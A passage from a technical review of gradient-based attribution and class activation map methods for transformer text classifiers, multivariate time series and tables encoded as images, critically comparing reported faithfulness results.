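| Sum of both layers | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The first row matches the effect of deleting each word. Removing "not" would raise the score by 2, and removing "good" would lower it by 1. The second row describes the positions correctly but does not show the effect of "not". Adding the rows, as AttCAT does apart from its attention weights, makes "good" look irrelevant and gives a total of twice the score. Each layer already accounts for the whole score, so a sum over 12 layers counts it many times.

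Chefer and colleagues' method follows the path from "not" to the position of "good", but its ReLU discards the negative contribution. Here "not" would get zero for the class "positive" and a high score only for the class "negative", so a user who explains just one class may miss the effect of "not".

In Qiang and colleagues' example, the scores shrink in deeper layers. The word "not" gets almost half of its total score of 0.72 from the first two layers, and all scores in the last layer round to zero. Qiang and colleagues attribute this to mixing, which makes the vectors at different positions more alike. The last layer's scores probably have a simpler explanation. The classifier uses only the classification token's final vector, so the gradient at every word is zero. The last layer, which Grad-CAM usually uses, is therefore a poor choice for BERT. Integrated gradients avoids mixing by scoring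 the input embeddings, which come before any attention layer.

### Contrast-CAT

The review "It is very slow" shows another weakness of AttCAT. BERT classified it as negative, but AttCAT did not give "slow" a high score. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, attribute such failures to parts of the token vectors that have nothing to do with the class. They subtract the vectors of a reference text before multiplying by the gradient:

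$$I_R(x)_i = \sum_l \bar A^l_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h^l_{ij}}\left(h^l_{ij}-R^l_{ij}\right)$$

$R^l_{ij}$ is the corresponding number for the reference, a training text for which the classifier gives the class in question a probability below 0.001. In the slow film example, the references were positive sentences such as "It is a whole lot of fun". With these references, "slow" got the highest score.

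The subtraction replaces the arbitrary zero point of the vector space with an explicit one. However, the formula pairs tokens by position, so it compares "slow" with "whole", the fourth word of that reference. The comparison presumably works because deeper vectors also describe the entire sentence, so the score of "slow" may partly reflect the difference between the two sentences rather than between the two words.

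Contrast-CAT uses 30 references per class and computes a separate map with each. It then runs a deletion test on every map, discards those that score less than one standard deviation above the mean, and averages the rest.

Han and colleagues compared it with 11 other methods on BERT, using Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews, SST-2 and IMDb. One of these methods was TIS (Transformer Input Sampling), which uses no gradients. It clusters the network's activations, uses the cluster centres to choose sets of tokens, and measures how the output changes when the other tokens are masked. The table shows the area under the AOPC curve when the highest-scored tokens are removed first.

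| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 0.424 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.335 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.312 | 0.235 | 0.356 | 0.266 |
| Chefer and colleagues (2020) | 0.461 | 0.473 | 0.432 | 0.458 |
| AttCAT | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 |
| TIS | 0.560 | 0.494 | 0.463 | 0.618 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |

Contrast-CAT's AOPC was on average 1.30 times that of the best competitor. Han and colleagues also report a 2.25-fold improvement in log-odds, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of the probability after deletion to the probability before. This second factor is hard to interpret because the published values are all positive, while the logarithm is negative whenever the probability falls. The values must be on some other scale.

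Most of Contrast-CAT's gain in AOPC came from discarding maps. With several references and attention weights but no selection, it averaged 0.556 over the four datasets, only slightly above 0.534 for TIS. Selection raised the average to 0.696. Maps are selected with a deletion test, and AOPC is also a deletion test, so part of the lead may come from searching for maps that score well on such tests. This may not matter to a user who wants to know which deletions change the prediction, but TIS and AttCAT might also improve with such a search.

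Using references from the same class as the text reduced AOPC on Amazon reviews from 0.703 to 0.144. Using all layers gave an AOPC 1.52 times as high as using only the second-to-last layer, which is further evidence against relying on one deep layer.

Han and colleagues' comparison may have been unfair to one competitor, attention weights times their gradients without the ReLU. On Amazon reviews, removing the tokens this method scored highest gave an AOPC of only 0.054, while removing the lowest-scored tokens first gave 0.707. In reverse order, its ranking would have averaged 0.689 over the four datasets, almost as much as Contrast-CAT. A reversed sign somewhere in the computation would explain this, and also why Grad-SAM, which keeps only positive gradients, did worse than plain attention here but better in Barkan and colleagues' tests.

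With GPT-2, AttCAT also ranked tokens in reverse order of importance on four of five datasets. The reversal was largest on IMDb, where its AOPC was 0.043 with the highest-scored tokens removed first and 0.679 with the lowest-scored removed first. Contrast-CAT's values were 0.706 and 0.023. An unsuitable zero point can cause such a reversal, so this result is better evidence for subtracting a reference than the average gain on BERT is.

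Contrast-CAT took about 2.1 seconds per text on SST-2, compared with 22.7 for TIS. Contrast-CAT needs a stored library of reference vectors, which grows with the number of classes.

### Grad-ELLM

GPT-2 and most current language models are generative, meaning they produce text one token at a time. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and the models have no classification token. To classify text with such a model, one prompts it to answer "Positive" or "Negative" and explains the score of the answer token.

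Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose a method for this, called Grad-ELLM. It uses the attention output $o$ at the last position, where the model computes its next token. This output is a weighted sum of the value vectors at all positions up to that point. If $y$ is the score of the next token and $w_k = \partial y/\partial o_k$ the gradient for coordinate $k$, token $i$ gets

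$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\lambda_i\,v_{ik}\Big)$$

in each layer, where $\lambda_i$ is the token's weight. Grad-ELLM then adds up several layers. Like Grad-CAM, it uses one weight per channel and a final ReLU. But the weight comes from a single position, so there is no average over positions that could hide differences in the gradient.

If $\lambda_i$ were the model's actual attention weights, the positions' sums before the ReLU would add up to exactly $\sum_k w_k o_k$. Huang and Chan instead rescale the similarities between query and keys to run from 0 to 1, because attention weights tend to concentrate on very few tokens. If three tokens have similarities of 10, 8 and 0, their attention weights are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00, while the rescaled weights are 1, 0.8 and 0. Rescaling therefore makes the second token look almost as important as the first, although its attention weight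 is much smaller. In an ordinary deletion test, the version with actual attention weights did better with Llama (0.284 against 0.269), and there was hardly any difference with Mistral.

One of Huang and Chan's examples is a long negative review containing the phrase "very little positive". Grad-ELLM highlighted the whole phrase, while other methods tended to mark "positive" or words near it. Grad-ELLM is also fast. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, it took 0.32 seconds per IMDb review, compared with 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients and 45.2 for Value Zeroing, which blanks one token at a time and reruns the model. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) also uses gradients to explain each generated token, but its maps show which parts of a picture mattered rather than which words.

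### Keeping the number of words equal

The larger contribution of Huang and Chan's paper is to the tests themselves. Ordinary deletion tests remove the top-ranked words outright, which can leave unnatural texts. To lessen this problem, two existing measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, blank embeddings at random instead. Soft-NS measures sufficiency by keeping each token with a probability equal to its attribution, scaled between 0 and 1. Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness by removing each token with that probability.

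Both compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If $\Delta_0$ is the distance after blanking the whole input, $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ the distance after keeping tokens by their scores and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ the distance after removing them by their scores, then

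$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Higher is better for both. However, a method with high scores for most tokens keeps more of the text and so has an advantage on Soft-NS, whether or not it ranks the tokens well. The results for Llama on IMDb show how large the differences were:

| Method | Expected number of words kept | Soft-NS |
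|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second, ahead of every established method, because they kept 80 words while most of the others kept about 20. On Soft-NC, random scores did no better than integrated gradients.

To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53. Taking square roots ($\alpha$ = 0.5) gives 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. The order of the scores stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

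They applied the corrected measures to Llama and Mistral on three classification datasets and two text generation datasets. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, TellMeWhy asks questions about stories, and WikiBio asks the model to continue biographies. These are the corrected Soft-NC results for Llama:

| Dataset | Grad-ELLM | DeepLIFT | Attention | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
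| IMDb | 0.437 | 0.404 | 0.433 | 0.412 |
| SST-2 | 0.315 | 0.306 | 0.296 | 0.312 |
| BoolQ | 2.398 | 2.228 | 1.574 | 1.888 |
| TellMeWhy | 0.649 | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.622 |
| WikiBio | 0.797 | 0.743 | 0.785 | 0.663 |
| Average | 0.919 | 0.887 | 0.768 | 0.779 |

Grad-ELLM leads narrowly on average, but only because of BoolQ. Values on BoolQ exceed 1 because removing some words changed the output more than blanking the entire input, and these large values dominate the average. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.550, DeepLIFT 0.552 and plain attention 0.567. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM led DeepLIFT by only 0.520 to 0.517. Huang and Chan also used the same measures to choose the number of layers for each dataset and model, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. This tuning could account for a lead of this size.

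No method was clearly best on the corrected Soft-NS. On Llama, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and gradient times input were nearly tied at 0.504 to 0.505, and Grad-ELLM scored 0.487. Giving words random scores yielded 0.427, so on average the methods identified useful words.

The advantage over random scores depended on how much of the text remained. For Llama on SST-2, most methods beat random scores on Soft-NS only when they kept between 50% and 65% of the words. On Soft-NC, some did so once the expected share of removed words reached about 60%. Huang and Chan conclude that most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ is above one half. They leave open whether the model needs that much context to do the task at all or whether the methods rank the most important words wrongly. Either explanation makes it harder to tell which two or three words decided a prediction. With Mistral on SST-2,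 random scores had the highest corrected Soft-NC, 0.466 against 0.431 for Grad-ELLM.

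## Time series with one or many variables

A sensor recording is ordered in time, so a heatmap over it can show when the evidence for a class appeared, much as a heatmap over a photograph shows where it is. But many recordings track several variables, such as the 12 leads of an electrocardiogram (ECG), and users also need to know which variable mattered. Most networks merge the variables in their first layer, so an ordinary class activation map has no separate scores for each variable.

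### A single signal

*Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) applied CAM to series with one variable. The network has three convolutional layers, with filters 8, 5 and 3 time steps wide, followed by global average pooling and a linear layer. The formula for the map is the same as for images, except that a time index replaces the row and column. The network has no pooling between its convolutional layers and moves its filters one step at a time, so the map has a value for every time step and doesn't need to be enlarged. Each value depends on 1 + 7 + 4 + 2 = 14 time steps of the series.

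The network also had the lowest error, including ties, on 18 of 44 datasets, more than any of the ten methods compared with it. On a dataset with three basic shapes, the maps highlighted a sharp drop for one class, a sharp rise followed by a gradual decline for another, and a long plateau for the third. These examples show only that the maps are plausible.

Electricity meters allow a stricter test, because researchers can record when each appliance ran. In *Few Labels are all you need*, Petralia, Boniol and colleagues (2025) trained several convolutional classifiers on household consumption, using labels that indicated only whether an appliance had run at some point within a long period. They then combined the classifiers' CAMs to locate the times when it was on. On four real datasets, this worked significantly better than an earlier method trained on equally sparse labels. It often matched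 methods trained on labels for every time step, while using up to a thousand times fewer labels. CAM provides all the detail the user needs here, because there is only one signal and the question is when something happened.

Networks that shorten the signal give coarser maps. If three layers each move their filters two steps at a time, 400 time steps become 50 cells, each standing for eight steps. Interpolation draws a smooth curve through these cells but can't recover the position of an event that lasted two steps.

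### How a network merges its variables

With $D$ variables, a filter in the first layer usually spans all of them. Boniol, Meftah and colleagues (2022), in *dCAM*, trace the problem to this step. In simplified form, the value of feature map $k$ at time $t$ is

$$A^k_t = f\Big(b_k + \sum_{j=1}^{D}\sum_{s} w^k_{js}\,x_{j,t+s}\Big)$$

where $x_{j,t+s}$ is the reading of variable $j$ at $s$ steps from time $t$. The result has an index for time but none for the variable. All later layers work with these sums, so the map has one value per moment.

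The same thing happens with photographs, where the first layer adds up red, green and blue values and the heatmap has one value per pixel. Photographs don't need a separate map for each colour. Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, note that all three colours carry necessary information, whereas time series often include variables that contribute nothing to classification or even hinder it.

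Suppose two machines each have a temperature sensor and a vibration sensor. A network has a single filter, one time step wide, that adds the two readings, and the score for "fault" is the sum of the filter's feature map.

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A, temperature | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Machine A, vibration | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Machine B, temperature | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Machine B, vibration | 0 | 3 | 0 |
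| Grad-CAM for either machine | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The map correctly marks the second moment, but a mechanic can't tell from it whether to check the cooling or the bearings. HiResCAM gives the same map, so averaging the gradient isn't the cause of the problem. Backpropagating to the sensors and multiplying each reading by its gradient does separate the machines, giving 3 and 1 for machine A and 1 and 3 for machine B. In a deeper network, these products would only be estimates.

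In *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025), CAM gives one score per pose in a recorded exercise, so a patient could learn when the exercise went wrong but not which joint to correct. Using Grad-CAM instead wouldn't help. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes a comparison on recordings of body joints in which CAM and Grad-CAM gave nearly identical maps. This is expected from their formulas, which agree except for negative values on the kind of network CAM requires.

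Grad-CAM's own sum can also merge the variables. The network in *MSCGC-KAN* (2026), which recognises emotions from brain signals, has feature maps aligned with the electrodes. Grad-CAM treats these maps as channels and adds them up, which again leaves a single curve for all electrodes.

### Rearranging the variables

One fix is to slide each filter along one variable at a time, so that the feature maps keep a row for every variable, but such a network can't detect patterns that depend on two variables together. Boniol and colleagues therefore developed dCAM (Dimension-wise Class Activation Map), which keeps filters that span all variables and changes the order of the variables in the input.

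For temperature, vibration and pressure, the input has three rows: temperature–vibration–pressure, vibration–pressure–temperature and pressure–temperature–vibration. The same filters process each row separately, with a different weight for each place in the row, and CAM gives each row its own curve over time. The curve belongs to an arrangement of variables, so it doesn't yet show which variable mattered. To find out, dCAM reorders the variables at random many times, 100 in most of the tests, and runs the trained network on each version. Let $\bar M_{dpt}$ be the average CAM value at time $t$ when variable $d$ stands in place $p$. The score is then

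$$\mathrm{dCAM}_{dt} = \mathrm{Var}_p\big(\bar M_{dpt}\big)\,\mu_t$$

where $\mu_t$ is, up to a constant factor, the average over all variables and places. The idea is that a variable matters if moving it changes the result.

Suppose that at one moment temperature is 3 and the other readings are 0, and that the only filter responds to the first place. The average CAM values for temperature in the three places are 3, 0 and 0, with a variance of 2. For vibration they are 0, 1.5 and 1.5, because temperature comes first in half of the arrangements that put vibration second or third. The variance is 0.5, and pressure has the same values. Temperature gets the highest score, but the other two each get a quarter of it although they contributed nothing. With ten variables, each of the others would get only 1/81 of temperature's score.

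With two variables, however, dCAM always gives both the same score, because moving one into first place moves the other into second. So it couldn't help the mechanic in the example above. Its map would also be blank for a filter that weights all places equally, since reordering the variables would change nothing. dCAM also doesn't show whether a variable counted for or against the class, because a variance is never negative.

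Boniol and colleagues tested the method on series into which they had inserted known patterns. In the easier task, one class had inserted patterns in two variables and the other had none. In the harder task, both classes had inserted patterns, but the patterns occurred in two variables at the same time in only one class. The table shows results for series made from the brightness curves of stars. The map scores are areas under the precision–recall curve. A score of 1 means that the map ranks all cells of the inserted patterns above all other cells.

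| Task and number of variables | Ordinary CAM | Separate filters | dCAM | Random map | Accuracy of dCAM's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, 10 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Easier, 40 | 0.008 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| Easier, 100 | 0.003 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.002 | 0.97 |
| Harder, 10 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.43 | 0.021 | 1.00 |
| Harder, 40 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.58 |
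| Harder, 100 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.56 |

Separate filters are clearly best when each variable can be judged alone. In the harder task, the network with separate filters did little better than guessing, with accuracies of 0.50 to 0.53, so it had learned almost nothing that its maps could show. dCAM found part of the pattern in both tasks, but failed in the harder one once its own network no longer classified accurately. A score of 1 is unrealistic because the network may need only part of an inserted pattern. Users can check how many of the reorderings the network classifies correctly, since a low share usually means a poor map.

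dCAM requires a lot of computation when there are many variables, because the work per filter grows with the square of their number and every map requires a run for each reordering. Boniol and colleagues nonetheless applied it to recordings of robot-assisted stitching with 76 variables. An earlier study with CAM had found that pulling the thread with the left hand distinguished novice surgeons. dCAM also identified the sensor for the angle of the left gripper, a detail more useful to a trainer. The dataset contained only 39 recordings, however.

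### dCAM against SHAP

Boniol and colleagues compared dCAM mainly with other class activation maps. Serramazza and colleagues compared it with SHAP on recordings of the heights of eight body points during the military press, a weightlifting exercise. They altered the parts of the recordings that each method rated highest and measured how far the accuracy of three other classifiers fell. On a scale from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, SHAP scored 1.00, dCAM 0.33 and random ratings 0.07. SHAP took 24 hours to run, compared with 15 minutes for dCAM.

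dCAM also ranked the hips as the most important body points. Classifiers given only one hip reached accuracies of 0.36 and 0.39, compared with about 0.60 for one elbow, and SHAP ranked the hips last. But the two methods explained different classifiers. SHAP explained ROCKET, which feeds the outputs of random filters to a linear model, and ROCKET was also one of the three classifiers used for scoring. The network behind dCAM may really have relied on the hips. The result shows that SHAP with ROCKET was better at finding where the information lay, which is a different matter from how faithfully dCAM described its own network.

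A second dataset, of jumps, is of little help in judging the methods, because random scores reached 0.99 on it. Serramazza and colleagues also advise against using a popular artificial benchmark on which they had tested both methods. A linear model that ignored time order classified the benchmark's series perfectly, so the benchmark doesn't require a method to find patterns over time.

### Separate filters beside shared ones

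The network in *XCM* (Fauvel, Lin and colleagues, 2021) processes a time series in two parallel branches. One slides filters along each variable separately, and the other uses filters that span all variables. Later layers combine the results. Grad-CAM on the first branch gives a map with a value for each variable at each time step. On the second branch it gives a single curve over time, which doesn't show which variables the evidence came from.

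To test the maps against a known answer, Fauvel and colleagues made 20 series of 100 steps with two variables. All were sine waves, except that in one class the first variable had a square signal between steps 60 and 80. They trained XCM and an older network, MTEX-CNN, on half of the series, and both classified the other half perfectly. Values above 0.6 in XCM's map ran from step 63 to step 76, an overlap of 0.65 with the true interval. MTEX-CNN's map for the variables ran from step 34 to step 83, an overlap of 0.41. Fauvel and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that MTEX-CNN shortens the signal inside the network, so its maps have to be enlarged. XCM was also smaller, with about 17,000 trainable parameters compared with 232,000 for MTEX-CNN.

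Both networks' maps also highlighted the second variable at regular intervals, although its sine wave was the same in both classes. Fauvel and colleagues consider this highlighting irrelevant because the pattern is uniform. But a user who wants to know which variable mattered would first have to recognise that the pattern is uniform. Grad-CAM measures activations from zero, so it can highlight a signal that adds the same amount to every score and so doesn't help distinguish the classes.

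On 30 public datasets, XCM had the best average rank for accuracy, 2.3 against 3.5 for the runner-up, though the difference was not statistically significant. Fauvel and colleagues also rate its explanations as perfectly faithful, based on an earlier finding that randomising the network's weights or training labels changes Grad-CAM maps. A map can pass that test and still be wrong. XCM averages gradients over variables as well as time, so a filter gets the same weight for a variable that raises the score and one that lowers it.

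### Scores for electrodes and ECG leads

Some researchers keep an ordinary network and use its input to compute the scores that Grad-CAM doesn't provide. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, trained networks to detect depression from electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of brain activity from 19 electrodes on the scalp. The data came from 70 patients and 70 healthy people, and average accuracy was 0.914 on people left out of training. Grad-CAM didn't give precise scores for electrodes, so they supplemented it with input times gradient.

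The electrode rankings from "GradCAM" and integrated gradients reportedly agreed almost perfectly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.93, where 1 means identical order. Grad-CAM's single curve over time can't rank electrodes, so the "GradCAM" ranking must come from the supplement, input times gradient. The agreement is unsurprising because integrated gradients is a closely related method that averages the gradient over a path from a baseline.

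Better support comes from a test that scrambled one electrode's signal at a time and measured the change in the prediction. Its ranking of the electrodes agreed closely with the one labelled "GradCAM", with a tau of 0.87. DeepSHAP, a faster approximation of SHAP, agreed much less with the other methods, with tau values of 0.36 to 0.44. The scores over time, which Grad-CAM can provide by itself, were unstable across people and training runs, and Šarčević and Frid based their analysis mainly on the electrodes.

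In *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025) used networks to locate an abnormal electrical pathway in the heart and wanted to score the ECG leads. They tried three input layouts: all 12 leads end to end, 12 parallel series, and a picture with one column per lead. The order of the columns in that picture is a convention, as it is in a table. They explained only the picture version, using Guided Grad-CAM, which includes gradients at the input. Lead V2 scored as the most informative. An earlier simulation study had also identified V2, but the 8,842 ECGs came from that same study and a model of one person's heart, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

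### Predicting engine failure

Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, found an adapted Grad-CAM to be the best of five methods for explaining how long an aircraft engine would last. This doesn't conflict with the EEG study, because the feature maps in the engine network keep an axis for the variables. The heatmaps have 20 variables by 160 moments. The adaptation also changes the weight of each channel $k$:

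$$\alpha^k_{tj} = \bar g^k + \beta\,\bar g^k_j + \sigma\,\bar g^k_t$$

Here $\bar g^k$ is the gradient averaged over the whole map, $\bar g^k_j$ is its average over time for variable $j$, and $\bar g^k_t$ is its average over variables at moment $t$. The best setting was $\beta = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0$, on the network's second layer. The $\beta$ term has a separate value for each variable because it averages only over time, though Solís-Martín and colleagues call it the time component. The gain therefore came from letting the weight differ between variables.

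Solís-Martín and colleagues used eight measures of quality. Grad-CAM had the highest value on five, but this is weaker evidence for it than it sounds. Two of the five were ties at or near the maximum, which most other methods also reached in some version. Two more depend on how much the prediction error changes after removing the features ranked as unimportant. This change should presumably be small if the explanation is good, yet they count Grad-CAM's large values as successes. The fifth measures whether similar inputs get similar explanations, and there Grad-CAM scored 0.653 and the next best method, LIME, scored 0.554.

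On the measure closest to a deletion test, Grad-CAM scored 0.741, above LRP (0.599) and plain gradients (0.450) but below the best versions of SHAP (0.800) and LIME (0.835). Solís-Martín and colleagues also searched over many Grad-CAM settings with the same measures they used for the comparison. None of the measures tested whether the map highlighted the right sensor, although the data came from a simulator with known types of failure.

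## Tables given to convolutional networks

The order of a table's columns carries no meaning, but a convolutional filter processes adjacent columns together, so this arbitrary order determines which columns share a cell of a class activation map. Researchers have tried to solve this by turning each row into an image that places related columns close together. They then use the Grad-CAM value at each column's position as that column's score. These scores often rank a sensible column highest, but there is little evidence that they reflect what the network computed.

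### Filters that slide over columns

Suppose a lender's table has columns for missed payments, income, debt and age, and one applicant's rescaled values are 3, 0, 2 and 0. A filter two columns wide adds each pair of neighbouring values, so the four columns give three cells.

| Order of the columns | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, income, debt, age | missed payments + income = 3 | income + debt = 2 | debt + age = 2 |
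| Missed payments, debt, income, age | missed payments + debt = 5 | debt + income = 2 | income + age = 0 |

In the first order, the highest cell covers missed payments and income, so a reader might conclude that income mattered, although its value added nothing. In the second order, debt takes income's place in that cell, even though the applicant is the same.

The column order also determines what the filter can detect. If the filter subtracts 4 from each sum and then applies ReLU, the combination of missed payments and debt produces an activation of 1 in the second order, while all three cells are zero in the first. Deeper layers can combine distant columns, but each of their cells covers more columns. A filter one column wide avoids shared cells, but Grad-CAM can still fail on it, as in the loan example with the blank map.

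Bazgir, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Representation of features as images with neighborhood dependencies* that filters sliding in one direction suit DNA, whose letters have a natural order. These filters don't suit measurements of gene activity or descriptions of chemical compounds, which have no such order.

A network can still learn from an arbitrary layout. Ersavas, Smith and Mattick (2024), in *Novel applications of Convolutional Neural Networks in the age of Transformers*, shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits in the same way for every picture. A ResNet-18 trained on the shuffled pictures lost only about two to three percentage points of accuracy, although a person could no longer recognise the digits. Good predictions therefore don't show that neighbouring pixels are related. In a shuffled picture, each cell of a coarse heatmap would cover a block of unrelated pixels.

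Many models for tables have no convolutional layer. Gómez-Martínez, Lara-Abelenda and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *LM-IGTD* that decision-tree models have dominated this field. A decision tree has no feature maps or gradients. A fully connected network has gradients, but its hidden units have no position among the columns. Grad-CAM as Selvaraju and colleagues defined it therefore doesn't apply to either.

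### Turning a row into a picture

Tabular-to-image encoding gives each column a fixed place in a picture and draws the row's value for that column there, usually as brightness. Each row becomes one picture that an ordinary image network can classify. The methods differ mainly in how they choose each column's place.

*DeepInsight* (Sharma, Vans and colleagues, 2019) describes each column by its values in the training rows. It then arranges the columns as points on a plane, using a method such as t-SNE that keeps similar items close together. It finds the smallest rectangle that contains all the points, rotates it upright and divides it into pixels. If several columns fall on the same pixel, it averages their values.

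REFINED, the method of Bazgir and colleagues, looks for positions whose distances match the differences between columns, and allows only one column per pixel. IGTD (Image Generator for Tabular Data), from Zhu, Brettin and colleagues (2021), in *Converting tabular data into images for deep learning with convolutional neural networks*, also gives each column its own pixel. It ranks all pairs of columns by how different they are and all pairs of pixels by how far apart they are. If $r_{ij}$ is the first rank for columns $i$ and $j$, and $q_{ij}$ is the second rank for their pixels, the error of a layout is

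$$\mathrm{err}=\sum_{i>j}\left|r_{ij}-q_{ij}\right|$$

IGTD starts from any layout and keeps swapping pairs of columns to reduce this error. TINTO places columns with t-SNE or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. According to *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* (2026), TINTO then blurs the picture so that values spread into neighbouring pixels.

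Such layouts can improve predictions. When Bazgir and colleagues predicted whether cancer cells would resist a drug, REFINED averaged 75.4% accuracy over 17 cell lines, compared with 71.6% for a network given the columns in random positions and 70.0% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On a similar task, Zhu and colleagues explained 85.6% of the variation in drug response with IGTD, 84.6% with DeepInsight and 82.5% with LightGBM, another tree-based model. They also warn that turning a table into pictures can't help if its columns are independent, because the pictures then have no relationships to show.

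### Reading the heat back

After training, the simplest way to score a column is to enlarge the Grad-CAM map to the size of the picture and look up the value at the column's pixel. This takes one forward and one backward pass per row, whereas SHAP and LIME need many runs of the model. It also works with existing image networks and software.

The lookup is much less precise than the picture suggests. Suppose a picture is 64 by 64 pixels and the last feature map has 8 by 8 cells. Each cell then covers 64 pixels, and neighbouring cell centres are eight pixels apart. Between a cell with heat 0.8 and one with 0.4, interpolation lowers the heat by 0.05 per pixel. If income lies at the first centre and rent one pixel towards the second, they score 0.80 and 0.75, even if rent has no effect on the network's output.

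Grad-CAM's heat spills onto neighbouring pixels, which rarely matters in photographs. But encodings that turn tables into images put correlated columns side by side, so the heat spills onto columns that a reader may want to tell apart. This is harmless to a doctor who only needs to know that tumour size mattered, but it can prevent a loan applicant from finding out whether the lender's model used income or rent.

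When two columns share a pixel, even a perfect heatmap can't separate them. DeepInsight averages their values, so 0.9 and 0.1 give the network the same input as two values of 0.5. The heatmap's score for that pixel describes the average, and a reader has no basis for dividing it between the columns.

A filter can also shift heat to the wrong pixel. Suppose a filter copies each pixel's value one pixel to the right. A value of 3 for missed payments produces an activation of 3 at the next pixel. Missed payments gets zero, and the whole 3 goes to the background if that pixel is blank, or to income if the pixel contains income. Neither a finer map nor HiResCAM would correct this, because the activation itself is in the wrong place.

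Some encodings leave much of the picture blank. Zhu and colleagues' DeepInsight pictures of 2,500 genes had 87,849 pixels, so at least 97% were blank. In a master's thesis, Mondragon Ruiz found that Grad-CAM also highlighted "extra pixels" next to those assigned to columns, especially with TINTO. The thesis also found that simple networks sometimes struggled to focus on the relevant columns in large pictures with many uninformative pixels. With TINTO, heat beside a column's pixel may show that the network used that column, because the blur spreads part of the column's value there. Reading only the column's own pixel misses this heat, but adding up the heat around it mixes in other columns.

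### VG-TIE

*VG-TIE* (Chushig-Muzo, López-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces an encoding designed to make both the picture and the heatmap readable. It first rescales each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training data. It then uses PCA to order the columns by their contribution to the main direction of variation, from largest to smallest, and again to give each column a place in a picture 64 pixels wide. If two columns fall on the same pixel, it moves them by one pixel.

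The picture also shows connections between columns. In the simpler version, a line joins two columns if every value between them in the sequence is lower than both. For the values 2, 1 and 3, a line joins the first and third columns. For 2, 2.5 and 3 it doesn't, because 2.5 is higher than 2. Neighbours in the sequence are always connected. The lines are blue, and brighter when both values are far from the mean. Each column appears as a soft-edged circle, green if its value is above the mean and red if below. The circle gets larger and brighter as the value gets further from the mean, but the brightness stops increasing at one standard deviation.

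To score column $j$ at position $(r_j,c_j)$, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues multiply the Grad-CAM heat $H$ by the average brightness of the three colours:

$$\phi_j = H(r_j,c_j)\times\frac{R(r_j,c_j)+G(r_j,c_j)+B(r_j,c_j)}{3}$$

They average these scores over all rows to get a global ranking. They also subtract the average for one class from the average for the other to get a "discriminative" ranking.

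A column at its mean has no circle, and its lines have zero brightness. Its pixel is therefore black unless something else overlaps it, and its score is zero however high its heat. This is reasonable for a model that only adds up deviations from the mean, but in other models an average value can itself be evidence. Suppose a model's score for "healthy" includes the term $2-z^2$, where $z$ is a patient's body temperature rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The term averages 1 over all patients but equals 2 for a patient with $z=0$. That patient's temperature raises the score by 1 compared with the average, yet VG-TIE would give the column zero.

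The opposite error is also possible. Suppose two columns have pixels with the same heat, 0.8, but the network uses only the second column. The first column's value is 2 standard deviations above the mean, and the second's is 0.2 standard deviations above. Without lines, their average brightness is about 0.33 and 0.07, so their scores are 0.27 and 0.05. The unused column therefore scores five times as high as the used one. Bright blue lines could double the first column's score, even though they show its relation to other columns.

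The scores, like Grad-CAM's heatmap values, are never negative, and green and red show only whether a column's value was high or low. The network also has two fully connected layers after its convolutions, so averaging the gradient can give columns the wrong scores, as it did in the loan example.

### Six datasets and five rankings

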